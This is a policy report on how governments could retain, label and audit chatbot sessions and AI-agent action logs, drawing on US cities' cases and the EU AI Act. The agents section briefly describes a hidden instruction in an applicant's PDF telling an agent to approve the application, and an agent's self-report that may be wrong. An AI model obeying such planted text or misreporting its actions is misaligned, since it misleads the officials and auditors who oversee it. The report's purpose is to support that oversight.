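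| What did it return? | Every output, with the name and version of the model |
| What did people change? | The final document and any drafts in between |
| Who approved the result? | The reviewer's name, the date and what the reviewer checked |

System instructions are text that the vendor or employer gives the chatbot before the user types anything. They can change the answers a great deal, and users often can't see them. HUD's written instructions to staff, for example, called eliminating a regulation "the default case". If a department put that wording into a chatbot's system instructions, an employee could ask a neutral question about a rule and get an answer slanted toward repeal, with nothing in the prompt to explain why.

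Attached files can be as important. Sanford reports that an Everett employee uploaded a draft tenant protection ordinance and asked ChatGPT what policy questions the city should consider. A reader needs that draft to judge the answer.

Software can record most of a log automatically, but a person usually has to enter the case number. Without that number, a reader must match chats to finished documents by comparing their text, which gets harder the more staff revise the documents.

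A chat log alone can't answer the last two questions, because they concern what happens after the user copies the text out of the chatbot. The City of Seattle's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy*, in effect since November 2023, requires a person to review every output before official use and departments to document how they conducted the review. Such documents would have settled much of the argument over whether anyone in Kingsland reviewed its ordinances.

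Seattle's rule on labels is looser. A label must name the AI system and the department or group that reviewed the text, but not the individual reviewer. The policy's example credits "a member of the Department of Human Services". An auditor would need that person's name. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly warns that under European law companies offer an organization chart as proof of human oversight when they need to show a named reviewer and what that person had authority to decide.

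### Why rerunning a prompt is not enough

If an agency keeps only its prompts, entering them again may not reproduce the original answers. Chatbots usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers a minute apart. Vendors also retire old models. An answer can depend on earlier messages in the session, details the chatbot has saved about the user, and web pages it looked up. One Bellingham planner told ChatGPT to search the internet for figures to update the city's comprehensive plan. The same search a year later might well find different figures.

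Justin Fox's prompt about humanities grants is about as easy to repeat as a prompt can be, because it was short and standard and required only a yes or no. But if a rerun changed just 5% of ChatGPT's answers about the 1,162 grants he submitted, 58 grants would get a different answer. A grantee who wants to know what ChatGPT answered about her project in 2025 therefore needs the original answer, since a new one might not match it.

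Rerunning a prompt is still a useful test. Suppose an expert submitted the High Point museum's grant description to the original model 100 times. If the model connected the new heating system to DEI 95 times, the prompt and model would reliably produce that result. If it did so only 10 times, the museum was unlucky to get that answer. But the expert would need a log of the exact text and model version, and the vendor would still have to offer that version.

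### Agents that act through other software

An agent is an AI system that can use other programs, for instance to send email or change a database. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which leaves a person to decide what to do with each output, an agent may act on its own output. When it does, the conversation can be the least informative part of the record.

Suppose a permit official tells an agent to "close the applications that are missing documents". The agent opens 400 files, sends 60 rejection letters and reports that it has finished. The chat consists of one prompt and one sentence. To find out whether the agent rejected the right applications, an auditor would need:

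- each action in order, with its time, the program the agent used and the exact content, such as the text of a letter
- what each program returned, including error messages
- whose account and permissions the agent used
- which actions a person approved, and what that person could see at the time
- the status of each application before and after
- any instructions the agent passed to other agents

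The agent's own report can't replace these records, because it may be wrong or leave things out. The email server and the permit database should keep their own records, which the agent should not be able to edit. The log should also include the documents the agent read, because their text can influence it. For example, an applicant could hide a line in a PDF telling the agent to approve the application, and an auditor who saw only the official's prompt would not see it. Rerunning the prompt would not help the auditor, and it might make the agent send the letters again.

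The National Archives treats an audit trail as a likely record if the agency captured it and used it in its business. Under a literal reading of that test, the permit agent's log might not be a record until someone opened it, even if it were the only account of why 60 people received rejections. The Federal Records Act's definition supports keeping the log because it is evidence of what the agency did.

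### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's requirement to log events suits agents better than rules about chats do. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system's operation, but the article doesn't generally require logs to include the text of prompts and outputs.

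The EU AI Act specifies minimum log fields for only one use, remote biometric identification, such as finding a suspect's face in footage of a crowd. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. Most chatbot logs lack the last of these fields.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for the companies that provide the systems. Each party must keep only the logs under its control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

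None of this applies yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, National Law Review reports. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products, the start date is now August 2, 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026).

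Even after 2027, these rules probably will not cover most of the uses that have caused disputes in the United States, because drafting a mayor's letter or a data center ordinance does not make a system high-risk.

### Four ways to keep chats

The simplest design is to keep every session for a fixed period. Seattle's 2023 policy makes this possible by requiring every approved tool to support the export of all prompts and outputs. Staff must also keep those records or be able to retrieve them on request. The city has since updated the policy and folded it into a broader one, according to its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) Program*.

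The 2023 policy, however, left the retention period to the city's records rules. A tool with an excellent export function could still delete each session after 30 days, and the city could not export it after that.

A second design sorts chatbot sessions by the user's seniority, as US agencies may do for email under the Capstone approach. According to the National Archives' *The Capstone Approach and Capstone GRS* (2015), one benefit is that more email of permanent value would reach the archives. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about GRS 6.1* (2025) states that agencies transfer senior officials' messages to the National Archives after 15 to 30 years and must keep most other staff's messages for at least seven years.

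Capstone already covers more than email. The Congressional Research Service's *Managing Electronic Messages from High-Level Officials Through Capstone* lists messages on platforms such as Zoom and Microsoft Teams. These are mostly messages between people, whereas a chatbot session has one human participant. In July 2026 the National Archives' *Draft General Records Schedule for Agency Review* asked agencies to comment on revisions to a schedule it titles "Email and Other Electronic Records". That title is broad enough to include chatbot sessions, but it doesn't establish that the schedule would cover them.

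Under the third design, staff keep only what they use in a decision. King County, which includes Seattle, does roughly this. Its Copilot Chat system stores sessions for 30 days, on the assumption that most are transitory. Employees must copy anything else into another record before then. King County's *Records Management Guidance* (2026) gives retention periods for common uses:

| Use of the chatbot | Retention |
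|---|---|
| Developing policies, budgets and contracts | 6 years |
| Answering the public's complaints or requests | 3 years |
| Developing media releases and internal reports | 2 years |
| Brainstorming, drafting and editing | None required |

The categories overlap. Drafting a policy counts as both "development of policies", which staff must keep for six years, and "drafting and editing", which they needn't keep. An employee who is busy or has something to hide can choose the second category.

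Saving a session is also tedious. Staff click a copy icon for each prompt or output and paste the text elsewhere. They can open an output in Word instead, but that takes more steps and leaves out the prompts. Either way, the copy may lack timestamps and the model version, and the employee can alter it.

The last design is to keep no chats and label the final document instead. Pennsylvania doesn't go this far, but its disclosure rule shows what a label could contain. The policy, as quoted by WPSU, requires the label to indicate whether AI generated the content "entirely or in part" and to identify the system and version.

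Officials disagree about when a label is necessary. Everett's communications manager, Simone Tarver, distinguishes text that AI produces "out of thin air" from text it produces from existing documents. She told Sanford the city was still discussing where the line is. Bellingham's communications director, Melissa Morin, thought staff need not disclose using ChatGPT to make technical language more readable. Pennsylvania's rule mostly avoids this problem by covering any portion of the content, however small.

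### Testing the designs on three cases

The table applies each design to the Bellingham mayor's letter for the Lummi Nation, Kingsland's data center ordinance and the canceled humanities grants. It assumes that the employer had access to the sessions. The two cities did not have this access, because their staff used consumer accounts.

| Design | Bellingham letter | Kingsland ordinance | Humanities grants |
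|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for two years | The prompt, the attached file and the output | The same, including DeKalb County's text | ChatGPT's answer on every grant submitted |
| By seniority | Depends on the period for assistants | Everything, for decades | Depends on the period for staff like Fox |
| Only what staff used | Probably nothing, if the assistant classed it as drafting | The first prompt and draft, if the city manager saved them | The answers copied into Fox's spreadsheet |
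| Label only | That ChatGPT wrote part of it | That ChatGPT wrote most of it, before the council voted | Probably nothing |

A fixed retention period works only if it is long enough for people to learn of a chat and request it or sue. Kingsland's city manager asked for the ordinance in December 2025, and Steven Hsieh requested the manager's chats the following fall, about nine months later. The Bellingham letter dates from 2024, and Sanford's article about it appeared in August 2025. If the logs had been kept only for the EU's six-month minimum, the Kingsland draft would have been gone before Hsieh's request, and the Bellingham draft probably before Sanford's article. Keeping logs for only 30 days is riskier. In the humanities grants case, ChatGPT's rationales existed by April 1, 2025, and the first groups sued on May 1, so automatic deletion could have removed the session before they filed.

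Two years would have been enough in all three cases, but some decisions have effects that last longer. Bellingham's contract for billing software runs for five years, and a dispute could arise in the fourth. A copy of the relevant sessions should therefore go into the contract file and stay there for as long as the file is kept.

Seniority is a poor guide to which chats matter, because senior people often have someone else write their prompts. Mayor Lund's assistant wrote the prompt for the Lummi letter, and the humanities endowment's acting chairman testified that he had not known ChatGPT wrote the rationales for the cancellations. Relying on seniority would do little harm under Capstone's seven-year minimum for most staff. But a cheaper version that kept junior employees' sessions for only a few months would preserve the chairman's chats for decades and could lose the ones that explain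 the cancellations.

Keeping only what staff used has a different weakness, because it relies on employees to save records that could be used against them. Under such a rule, Spell would probably have saved his prompt for the ordinance. He would have had less reason to save his prompt after the vote about rewording an email "without sound like we broke the law". The Bellingham employee who wanted to exclude a bidder would have had to file the evidence of that intent.

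Labels, unlike logs, inform people in time to act. If the draft had been labeled, the Kingsland council could have asked before the vote who had checked it, whereas the log came out months after the ordinance was gone. But a label would not have shown that the text came from rules DeKalb County had only proposed. A rule about AI-generated text might not have covered the humanities grants, because ChatGPT helped to select grants for cancellation and the form letters need not have contained any text it wrote.

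None of the designs fully records who approved the result. The government called ChatGPT an "intermediary step" in the grant review. According to SDNY Blog, Judge McMahon rejected that description because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion, and she found no "meaningful review" of the rationales. A log can show which tool was used and what the prompt included or omitted. Techdirt's *Court To DOGE Bros* quotes McMahon's observation that Fox did not ask ChatGPT to consider a project's purpose, methodology or scholarly substance, which anyone can confirm by reading the prompt. The lack of review was harder to establish and took depositions. A required sign-off would at least have shown who signed or that no one had.

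Combining designs would work better than using any one alone. An agency could keep every session for two years, copy the sessions behind each significant decision into that decision's file, and label the final document with the reviewer's name. This costs more than labels alone, but it doesn't depend on employees to save evidence that might embarrass them.

### Who should hold the copy

The employer should hold the main copy, in a system that exports sessions automatically. An employee who held it could selectively delete sessions, and a copy held by the vendor would depend on the vendor's deletion schedule and contract. Within the employer, a records office is a better custodian than the department whose decisions the chats concern. That may not be enough in a small city, where the manager often supervises the records clerk. A state archive or auditor could hold a second copy.

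### Privacy, security and search

A complete log contains a lot that has nothing to do with government decisions. Bellingham and Everett employees asked ChatGPT how to decline a birthday party invitation and how to help an employee with ADHD be more productive. Several had it write cover letters for other jobs, so a manager who could browse the logs freely would learn who was planning to leave. The logs can also affect people who never used the chatbot, as when one employee asked how to "tell if a coworker is addicted to AI".

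The Capstone rules offer a partial solution. The National Archives expects agencies to remove personal and transitory messages from senior officials' accounts, as far as possible, before transferring the accounts. Chatbots could let users mark a session as personal when they start it. Some users would abuse this option, so the agency should keep marked sessions for a while too, and let a records officer check a sample. Managers should have to state a reason before opening anyone's sessions, and the system should record each time someone does.

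Storing everything in one place also makes it a better target for hackers. Some of the chat logs that Sanford requested contained city code for tracking homeless encampments or details of an active police investigation. Seattle's 2023 policy reduces the risk by barring staff from entering confidential data unless the tool has suitable enterprise controls. An agency can also avoid copying attached files that are already in its records system. The log can instead store a link and a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. If someone changes the file, the hash will no longer match. An agency that stores links this way must keep the original files for as long as the log.

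A city with 500 chatbot users who each held one session every working day would accumulate about 125,000 sessions a year, too many to read through to find the ones behind a single letter. If each significant session carried a case number, a clerk could find the relevant ones in minutes and would need to redact only those.

Entering the number and a reviewer's name might take a minute. The Shapiro administration told WPSU that ChatGPT saved the 175 participants in its pilot about 95 minutes a day. If that estimate is roughly right, staff have time to make the entry.

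### Officials who move to consumer accounts

The most serious objection to strict logging is that it will push officials toward accounts their employer can't see. They can do this easily. Lund used ChatGPT and Claude without logging in, and Seattle employees used ChatGPT although the city had not authorized it. But nobody seems to have measured how often logging has this effect.

An agency could look for signs that staff have moved to consumer accounts by comparing its logs with the share of AI-written text in its published documents. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* used AI-text detection software on more than 3,000 documents from ten American and Chinese government sources, and found statistically significant signs of AI writing in four of the sources by 2026. If an agency's logged sessions fell sharply after it adopted a stricter retention rule, but the share of AI-written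 text in its documents did not, some staff had probably switched to consumer accounts.

The comparison would be crude. The researchers warn that paraphrasing can defeat detectors and that public monitoring could encourage countermeasures. They recommend reporting overall trends rather than making confident claims about single documents, so the method would be a poor basis for accusing a particular employee.

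Giving staff a good chatbot may do more to preserve records than policing which ones they use. Kingsland's city manager used a free account and would probably have accepted a better one from the city. Pennsylvania paid a little over $25 per employee per month for its licenses, which is cheap compared with the cost of reconstructing a decision after the chats are gone.

### Keeping a log without publishing it

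Officials might object less to keeping chats if they did not also have to publish them. The EU AI Act separates keeping logs from publishing them. If a regulator investigates, the provider must give it access to the automatic logs, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*. This duty does not extend to requests from the public.

In the United States, whether the public can obtain a retained chat depends on the access law. According to Seattle's 2023 policy, anything a generative AI vendor stores for the city may be a public record, so a longer retention period in Washington State gives requesters more to ask for. Pennsylvania can keep its employees' chats and withhold many of them as personal notes. A legislature that wanted agencies to keep more could protect chats while a decision is pending and open them afterward, with redactions, much as Washington's deliberative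 process exemption already does.

A closed log is useful only if someone with access reads it. Bellingham brought in an investigator to look into its billing contract after reporters read the prompts and asked the city about them. If the city had kept the prompts in an archive that only auditors could open, they might still be unread. Courts are a more reliable check in some cases, because the opposing party has a reason to read the log. According to ACLS, the court released the spreadsheets of the humanities endowment's ratings and DOGE's own review to the public in March 2026. But people are unlikely to sue over a letter supporting a grant application, so a court would probably never see the log behind it.

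Agencies could reduce this problem by publishing an index of the sessions behind each public decision. It would list the date, the chatbot and the user's job title, but not the text. A Kingsland resident could then have learned that the city manager had used ChatGPT on the ordinance in December, and asked the council to look at the session before voting. The index would also expose some gaps. If a document's label credited ChatGPT but the index listed no session, the official had probably used an account that the agency could not search.
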